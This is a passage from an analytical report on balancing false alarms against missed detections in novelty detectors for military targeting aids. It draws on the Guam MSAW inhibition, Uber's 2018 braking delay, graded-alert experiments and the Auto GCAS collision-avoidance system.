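The robot researchers could also choose how heavily to weigh each kind of error and test whether different weights changed the result. A military unit would have to decide how many wasted checks are as bad as one strike on a bus. If nobody makes that decision openly, the threshold is likely to depend on who complains most.

### Why loosening goes too far

People complain about false flags far more than about missed novelties because they see the false flags. A false flag interrupts an operator, who may complain the same day. A missed novelty changes nothing on the screen, so it is noticed only if someone later discovers that the label was wrong and checks whether the detector had flagged the object.

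Suppose developers regard a missed novel object as ten times as bad as a false flag, but learn of only one miss in 20. On average, each miss then counts as half a false flag in their decisions. If they choose the threshold that minimises the harm they know about, the detector in the running example will catch about 51% of novel objects instead of 83%. The operator will get roughly one false flag an hour, so the detector will seem excellent.

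The benefits of loosening also appear sooner than the harms. If developers reduce the detection rate from 95% to 80%, false alarms fall from 99 to about 14 an hour, and operators will notice within the first hour. To notice the extra misses, the unit needs a set of objects it knows were novel. Among 50 such objects, the detector would miss two or three before the change and about ten after it. A unit that confirms one novel object a month would need more than four years to collect 50.

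In 2003, the Air Force banned Patriot crews from firing without permission. Like loosening a threshold, this reduced the risk of firing on a false alarm but raised the risk of missing a real missile, though no threshold changed. No more ballistic missiles came, so the ban's possible harm never became visible.

### A threshold that rose after correct alarms

A threshold can also drift too far without any complaints if software adjusts it using the wrong feedback. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot monitor that adjusts its own threshold, aiming to raise an alarm on 10% of successful attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold rises by 0.045 when an attempt succeeds despite an alarm and falls by 0.005 when an attempt succeeds without one. These changes balance at the 10% target. The threshold does not move after a failure, because an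 alarm on a failing attempt is correct.

The researchers compared this rule with one that made the same adjustments after every attempt, including failures.

| When the threshold changes | Successful attempts flagged | Failing attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| After successes only | 8.2% | 94.1% |
| After every attempt | 0.5% | 29.4% |

Under the second rule, correct alarms also raised the threshold, so the software adjusted it toward an alarm rate of 10% across all attempts. Far more than 10% of attempts failed, so the software could reach that rate only by missing most failures. The numbers fit this explanation, since flagging 29.4% of failures and 0.5% of successes would produce alarms on about 10% of all attempts if a third of attempts fail.

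The comparison comes from one set of simulated tasks, which the researchers had also used to design the monitor, and it counts alarms that came late in an attempt. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller elsewhere, but the cause would be the same wherever failures are common.

A unit could make the same mistake by setting a quota for flags. Suppose it adopts the process industry's target of 12 alarms an hour and loosens the threshold whenever the detector exceeds that rate. When the enemy brings in new vehicles, true flags increase, so the unit loosens the threshold just as novel objects become more common. Under the likelihood ratio rule, it should do the opposite, because a larger p lowers the ratio required for a flag.

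The rule that worked would be hard to copy in a targeting aid because it requires someone to establish how each attempt ended. That is usually easy when a robot is picking up a block, but even then, Jadhav and colleagues warn that outcomes can be late, wrong or missing, and that nobody can observe how a stopped attempt would have ended. A targeting unit would need to confirm which objects were familiar, and it often cannot.

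The rule also does not guarantee a steady false alarm rate. When both the lighting and the objects changed, the monitor flagged 19 to 37% of successful attempts, although its target was 10%.

### The low-altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill while approaching Guam at night. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's account, *Boeing 747-300*. Guam's controllers had the same minimum safe altitude warning system as those on the US mainland, but it gave no alert because staff had disabled it in almost all of Guam's airspace.

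According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff prepared new settings for Guam's minimum safe altitude warning in March 1993 to get rid of numerous nuisance alerts. The settings limited the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, which covered less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles and none of the area near the runways. Staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre reportedly agreed to use the settings until they found a better solution. No document records the agreement. The settings took effect in February 1995 and stayed in place for two and a half years.

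The FAA had several chances to notice the problem. According to a July 1995 evaluation of the Guam facility, the warning was inhibited and pilots had received a notice, but investigators could not find one. The NTSB reports that the FAA was reviewing the warning's settings nationwide that year, and that its records show a review of Guam that July. In January 1996, the FAA told the NTSB that the national review was complete. Three months later, a new version of the software went into use at Guam with the same ring.

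The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, with settings that reduced unnecessary alerts. The system then averaged 18 nuisance alarms a day. By 1997, at least, Guam's staff could therefore have kept the warning on without an unbearable number of alerts. A better solution may have been harder to find in 1993, but the chronology mentions no attempt to find one before the crash.

A working warning might not have saved the aircraft, since a controller would have had to pass it on and the crew respond in time. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the captain's handling of the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it. It listed the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning and failure to manage the system properly as contributing factors.

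The NTSB describes other places where the same warning was partly or wholly ineffective.

| Place | What limited the warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas City, 1989 | The system gave no alerts in an area near the runway, to reduce false ones | An airliner descended too early in that area and hit four power cables |
| Brandywine, Maryland, 1996 | Heavy paper covered the only speaker for the warning in the radar room | A light aircraft crashed after four alerts that controllers did not recall, killing three people |
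| Aspen, Colorado, 1997 | The FAA had taken the warning out of service because mountains caused many false alerts | The FAA told pilots that the warning was off |

At Brandywine, an investigator found the paper on a visit after the crash, so it may not have been there at the time. Covering a speaker has much the same effect as muting every alert, but it leaves no trace in the software. At Aspen, pilots at least knew they could not rely on the warning.

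After the Kansas City incident, the NTSB asked the FAA to keep areas without alerts as small as possible, and the FAA reported in October 1993 that it had issued guidance. That guidance should have helped prevent the gap at Guam, where new settings took effect 16 months later.

The guidance may have had little effect because responsibility for the settings was unclear. After the Guam crash, the FAA surveyed 105 air traffic staff and got different answers about who had the authority to change the settings. It also found that confusing documentation had led staff at three facilities to enter warning altitudes incorrectly. At two of them the altitudes were hundreds of feet too low, which made the warning less sensitive although nobody had decided to loosen it.

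### Uber's one-second delay

Uber delayed its self-driving test cars' response to emergencies to reduce the effect of false alarms. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The NTSB found that the car's software had a feature called action suppression, which made it wait one second before braking when it detected an emergency that required hard braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take control, but the software did not alert them when the delay began. Uber said it used the delay because it feared false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

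The delay worked somewhat like the persistence rule described earlier. Waiting for three video frames adds little delay, but the one-second delay in Tempe used up most of the time that remained.

| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | 44 mph | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | 44–45 mph | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
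| 1.2 seconds | 43 mph | The software predicts a collision, and the delay begins |
| 0.2 seconds | 41 mph | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car starts to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 seconds | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software's earlier mistakes mattered more than the delay. It discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement each time the classification changed, and it assumed that unknown objects stayed still. As a result, it predicted the collision too late for the car to stop within its braking limits.

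Removing only the delay would have changed little. Uber had programmed the car not to brake hard if braking could reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it, so the main difference would have been an alert one second earlier. The operator, who had been looking down for about five seconds, looked up at about the time that earlier alert would have sounded.

Braking immediately would have required changing that rule too. A rough calculation suggests that it would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been below 30 mph. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.

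Uber relied on its operators to handle the emergencies that the software did not, much as Patriot's developers had relied on their crews. But the operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had gone from two people per test car to one, and it rarely checked whether operators were following its rules. These decisions made the human backup less dependable, while the delay reduced the protection from the software.

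After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it, and reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. The delay may therefore have been unnecessary, but the new tests were much easier. The cars drove on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash. Uber had also changed how the software predicted pedestrians' movements.

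## Ways to cut the burden without losing the warnings

A unit can reduce the load on its operators without loosening the threshold. It can change how and when flags appear, give operators better information about them, or have the aid withhold doubtful labels instead of flagging them. The evidence for these remedies is uneven, and most of it concerns alarms other than novelty flags.

### Graded alerts

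In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed alarms that show how likely they are to be true. The usual design has two thresholds. A score above the lower threshold produces a warning, which may well be false, and a score above the higher one produces an alarm, which is much more likely to be true.

Suppose engineers keep the running example's threshold for warnings and add a second threshold that 80% of novel objects score above. Under the bell-curve assumption, the 118 flags an hour divide as follows.

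| Level | True flags an hour | False flags an hour | PPV | Checking time an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 14 | 53% | 7.5 minutes |
| Warning | 3 | 85 | 3% | 22 minutes |

A busy operator can check only the alarms, which has the same effect as loosening the threshold. With more time, the operator can also check the warnings, which takes about seven minutes for each extra novel object.

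Sorkin and colleagues tested only four people and found a benefit only under high workload. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin later ran larger experiments in the plant simulation described earlier. In one, 60 people used either a single red alarm or a graded version. Both systems raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. The graded version split these into 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms, 14 of which were true.

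| Response | Single alarm | Graded: alarms | Graded: warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted, when no check was possible | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Checked first, when a check was possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Acted without checking, when a check was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |

When no check was possible, people with graded alerts made fewer wrong decisions. When they could check, both groups decided equally well, but the graded group made about 54 checks per 100 containers, compared with 63 for the other group. The graded group also completed more supply orders in both cases. People still ignored most warnings when they could not check them, so the cry wolf effect remained, but it shifted to the alerts that mattered least.

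A second Berlin experiment was less favourable to grading. Sixty students, none of whom could check an alert, each used one of four systems: a sensitive single alarm with a PPV of 43%, a single alarm with a loosened threshold and a PPV of 69%, or one of two graded systems. The loosened alarm gave the best results, including the fewest missed faults. Its settings imply that it caught only about 73% of faulty containers, compared with 97% for the sensitive alarm, but the students acted on almost every alarm it raised. A three-level graded system also beat the sensitive alarm at separating good containers from bad, though most of its users ignored the lowest level.

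Grading therefore helps most when operators can check a flag, and loosening the threshold may work better when they can't. However, the students' faults were common, occurring in 30% of containers. In the running example, reaching a PPV of 69% would require engineers to loosen the threshold until the detector missed almost six novel objects an hour instead of one.

Grades also become unreliable when conditions change. A snowfall could raise every score above the higher threshold, so that every object produces an alarm. The grade also reflects how unusual an object looks, which Rainey and colleagues found to be a poor guide to whether its label is wrong. Engineers would do better to base the levels on measured labelling errors, if they have enough objects of known identity to measure them.

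### Grouping flags and holding them back

Like a persistence rule, grouping reduces the number of flags by combining evidence over time. If the detector flags one truck in every video frame for 20 seconds, tracking software can replace 600 flags with one. The operator could then mark the truck as checked, and the software would not flag it again unless the label changed or the score rose sharply.

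Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, point out that air traffic controllers cannot tell the system that they have dealt with a conflict, so it cannot suppress the alert while monitoring the aircraft in the background. The main danger in suppressing novelty flags this way is a tracking error. If a bus passes a truck that the operator has already checked and the tracker confuses the two, the system will wrongly suppress flags on the bus.

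Software can also group flags by cause. In the snowfall example, one message that most of the scene is unfamiliar could replace 1,900 flags an hour. The message would be accurate and would save almost eight hours of checking, but it would also hide the flags for any new vehicle types in the snow. The operator would learn only that the aid is unreliable that day, and would have to decide whether to keep using its labels.

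The burden depends on when alerts arrive as well as how many there are. Airliners hold back many minor alerts during take-off, and a targeting aid could do the same while a crew guides a weapon. At 118 flags an hour, a two-minute engagement would delay about four flags, which take a minute to check afterwards, but an hour-long battle would delay all 118.

Holding flags back requires a way to rank them. Ruskin and colleagues propose four priority levels for controllers' alerts, from immediate danger down to equipment faults. For a targeting aid, distance from the aim point is a safer basis for ranking than the object's label, because the flag exists precisely because that label may be wrong. If the software labels a missile launcher "truck", it may also give the flag a low priority. The software should never hold back a flag on the object the crew is about to hit. The Washington collision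 showed the danger of suppressing alerts, since the jet's warning system withheld its strongest advisory at the height where the crew needed it.

### Helping the operator judge a flag

A flag could name the unfamiliar feature, such as "snow cover" or "hull outline". This is easy for a detector that checks brightness and other simple properties, like the one Dario and colleagues tested. A detector that measures distances between lists of 256 numbers can't easily do this because those numbers have no names, but it could show the operator the most similar reference images to compare with the object.

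There is little direct evidence that either method helps. Naming the unusual feature could also do harm, because an operator who reads "snow cover" may dismiss the flag without asking whether the snow has changed the label. The case for a quick check is stronger. In the plant simulation, an eight-second check that always gave the right answer almost eliminated the cry wolf effect. If a button that pointed a second sensor at the object cut each check from 15 seconds to five, checking in the running example would take about ten minutes an hour instead of 29.5. The benefit would be smaller if the second sensor's output were also hard to interpret, as the airport screeners' X-ray images were.

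Telling operators the PPV takes almost no effort. In the Canadian combat identification research that Bryant summarises, people relied on an aid more appropriately once they knew how reliable it was. But appropriate reliance can mean ignoring more flags, as many of the plant students did when the PPV was low. An operator who learns that 84% of flags are false therefore also needs to know how much harm a missed novelty can do.

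The figure can also become outdated. If novel objects become ten times rarer, a posted figure of 16% will be too high by a factor of eight. Operators also need to understand what the figure counts. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of a smoke detector set off by burnt toast. The detector has worked correctly, but people call the alarm false because there was no fire. An operator may similarly count every nuisance flag as false and conclude that the stated PPV is too high.

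Trainers can also add recorded images of unfamiliar vehicles, so that operators see more true flags, and tell operators afterwards which flags were right. Suppose one object in a thousand is novel and trainers add ten more novel objects an hour. The share of flags that are true rises from about 2% to 10%, and a true flag appears about every five minutes instead of every half hour. The extra flags add about 2.4 minutes of checking per hour.

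Airports do something similar with simulated explosives, but there is little evidence on how long the benefit lasts. An operator who gets used to a PPV of 10% in training may stop responding when it falls to 2% on deployment. Planting images during real operations could prevent that, but someone might call a strike on a vehicle that is not there. The software would have to reveal each planted object before anyone could act on it or pass it to another unit.

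### Withholding the label

The aid can show no label for an unfamiliar input, instead of showing a label with a flag. The trade site Unmanned Systems Technology describes commercial target recognition software from Sightline Intelligence that rejects unfamiliar inputs instead of forcing a classification. According to the description, this approach reduces false classifications, lowers operators' mental load and increases their trust. These are the vendor's claims, and the description includes no data to support them.

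The claim about mental load depends on what the operator does with an unlabelled object. In the running example, the aid would withhold 118 labels an hour. Identifying those objects by eye, at ten seconds each, would take almost 20 minutes, only a third less than checking the flags.

If the operator skips the flagged objects instead, this saves the work of checking them but misses some targets. Of the 118 objects, 99 are familiar, and the aid would probably have labelled most of them correctly. If one in 20 of these is hostile, the operator misses about five targets an hour. In return, the operator avoids the wrong labels on novel objects, four to nine an hour at the error rates Rainey and colleagues measured. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much harm a wrong strike does compared with a missed target. When snow makes everything unfamiliar, the aid would withhold 1,900 labels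 an hour and become nearly useless.

Operators can also misread a missing label. The crew of USS Gettysburg saw two friendly jets as "unknown" and concluded that they were missiles. A unit that adopts this remedy therefore needs a rule for what operators should do with unlabelled objects. A pilot whose runway-finding aid goes blank can usually climb away and try again, but an air defence crew facing a possible missile cannot postpone its decision.

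Falling back to a simpler mode loses less information. The aid could replace "tank" with "vehicle", which is also correct for a bus, or show only a radar track's speed and height. A system that normally fires by itself could wait for an operator's authorisation whenever its detector flags a track. That would have given the Patriot crews more control, but it would also delay shots at real missiles of an unfamiliar type.

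### A safety system that waits until the last moment

The US Air Force faced the nuisance problem when it developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for fighter aircraft. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. Unlike a terrain warning, it works even if the pilot is unconscious.

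*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and if it interferes with combat flying, it may be off when they need it.

To find out how late a recovery must start to avoid being a nuisance, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The engineers also calculated the last moment at which the hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground. The time between these two points is the "nuisance budget". A recovery that starts within it is late enough for pilots to accept and early enough to clear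 the ground. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022), the original plan was to intervene within 1.5 seconds of the point of no return.

Triggering on the time left to climb instead of on height removes many unnecessary interventions. The terrain alerts on Hageland's aircraft began at 700 feet even if the pilot was flying level over open ground. Auto GCAS does not have to intervene when an aircraft is low but still has time to climb. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up before the last moment, so in most of the remaining cases the pilot needs help.

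The system has a good record, although counts of its saves differ. In *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022), Air Force Safety Center officials said it had saved 11 F-16s since 2014 and that three F-22 incidents should also count. They put the number of people saved at 15. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, considered only one of the F-22 incidents a definite save. Its *Auto GCAS* page credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli arm said the system had saved at least that many of each, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

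These counts do not include unnecessary activations, for which there is no comparable public figure. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. That is about 16 per flight, so the testers must have provoked most of them. The result shows that the recovery works, but it does not measure how often the system activates unnecessarily. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) says that some nuisance activations are to be expected in military use. Its project team included people who had tested the system on military jets.

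Pilots seem to accept the system. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted it mainly because it could avoid false alarms. The pilots also valued seeing it work and having two arrows on the display that move toward each other as an activation approaches. Test pilots may be unusually well informed, but a Safety Center engineer told Cremedas that pilots in general had gone from resisting the system to accepting it.

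### Could a novelty detector wait too?

The nearest equivalent would be a detector that flags an object only when the operator is about to act on its label. Suppose the operator selects 20 of the 2,000 objects each hour as possible targets, and these are novel as often as the rest. The detector would raise about 1.2 flags an hour instead of 118, which would take 18 seconds to check. The PPV would still be 16%, but each flag would concern an object that somebody was about to strike, so the check would be easy to justify.

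This method doesn't help if the software labels an unfamiliar missile launcher "bus", because the operator never selects it and so never sees a flag. A flag may also come too late for a check, as the alert did in Uber's test car. The method therefore suits deliberate strikes on buildings or parked vehicles better than air defence.

A novelty detector would struggle to meet the other conditions that make Auto GCAS work. Auto GCAS can calculate the last moment for a recovery from the laws of motion, but no such calculation links a novelty score to a wrong label. Auto GCAS also has one response that is nearly always safe. A novelty detector can at most stop an engagement, which protects a friendly aircraft but could lose the ship if the target is a real missile. Losing the ship would violate the first principle, to do no harm.

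Developers could still borrow the method to set the threshold. They could show operators images with steadily heavier snow or fog, record when each operator asks for a second look, and compare these points with the aid's measured accuracy. If the aid starts to fail well before operators become doubtful, a flag in that interval would alert them to a problem they had not noticed. If operators become doubtful first, most flags would be unnecessary.

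### What the standards require

The US certification rule for airliner alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts and to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. Crews must not be able to use the control that silences a faulty alert by accident or out of habit, and the aircraft must show clearly that the alert is off. The rule sets no maximum number of false alerts per hour and no minimum PPV.

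The 1999 edition of the US military's human engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472F, was stricter, requiring designers of audio displays to preclude false alarms. If a detector's scores for normal and novel inputs overlap, it can do that only by never raising an alarm, so the requirement doesn't help developers choose a threshold.

LeClair and colleagues draw a more useful distinction in their proposal for certifying Auto GCAS on small civilian aircraft. The FAA sponsored the proposal but has not adopted it as policy. It defines a nuisance alert much as the FAA's airliner guidance does, but classifies an unwanted activation as a safety problem rather than a nuisance if it could lead to a dangerous situation unless the pilot steps in.

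An unnecessary flag on a parked truck is a nuisance, but a flag that stops a ship from firing at an incoming missile is a safety problem, even if the missile really is novel. Developers should therefore set separate limits for flags that only inform the operator and flags that block an engagement.

### A test with operators

An evaluator could compare these remedies by giving operators recorded sensor data in which the identity of every object is known, while they also do their usual radio and reporting work. Some operators would use the aid without flags, some with ordinary flags and some with the remedy under test. The evaluator would plant novel objects at a realistic rate, some labeled wrongly and some correctly.

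| Measure | How to obtain it | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Realised PPV | Count the share of flags on novel objects and, separately, the share on wrongly labelled objects | Too many novel objects in the recording |
| Flags per hour | Record the average and the busiest ten minutes | A scenario without snow, decoys or other causes of clusters |
| Response rate | Count how many planted true flags operators check before they act on the label | Operators who know they are in a test and check more than usual |
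| Response delay | Time each check from the moment the flag appears | An average that hides a few very late responses |
| Time lost from other tasks | Compare radio and reporting work with and without flags | Side tasks that are easier than real ones |
| Muting | Log when operators mute flags, for how long and what they miss | Informal methods, such as covering a speaker |

A response delay is hard to interpret without knowing how much time the operator had. Sherry (2025) measures an operator's intervention against the time between the event that should prompt it and the resulting hazard. A 30-second response is fast enough for a parked vehicle, but in the earlier air defence example it uses more than a third of the time before the missile arrives. The evaluator should therefore report the share of responses that came in time as well as the average delay.

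The evaluator should also assess benefits and nuisance separately. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* treats protection and nuisance as separate characteristics, and its definition of nuisance includes cases where the system wrongly inhibits the pilot or wrongly intervenes. For a targeting aid, this means counting the correct labels that operators abandoned because of a flag.

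Testing how often operators respond to planted novel objects takes many hours if the objects are as rare as they are in service. About 100 planted events are enough to estimate the response rate to within ten percentage points. At two events an hour, that requires 50 hours of work, or a little over four hours from each of 12 operators. The actual number of hours should be higher, because responses from the same person tend to be alike.

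The evaluator can then multiply the results to find the share of novel objects that the detector and operator catch together. Suppose a detector flags 95% of novel objects, operators leave the flags on 80% of the time, and they respond in time to 70% of the true flags they see. Together they catch 53%. If a remedy lowers the detection rate to 85% but raises the other two figures to 95% and 90%, they catch 73%. Operators may mute flags more often after months of service, so the evaluator should repeat the test during a deployment.
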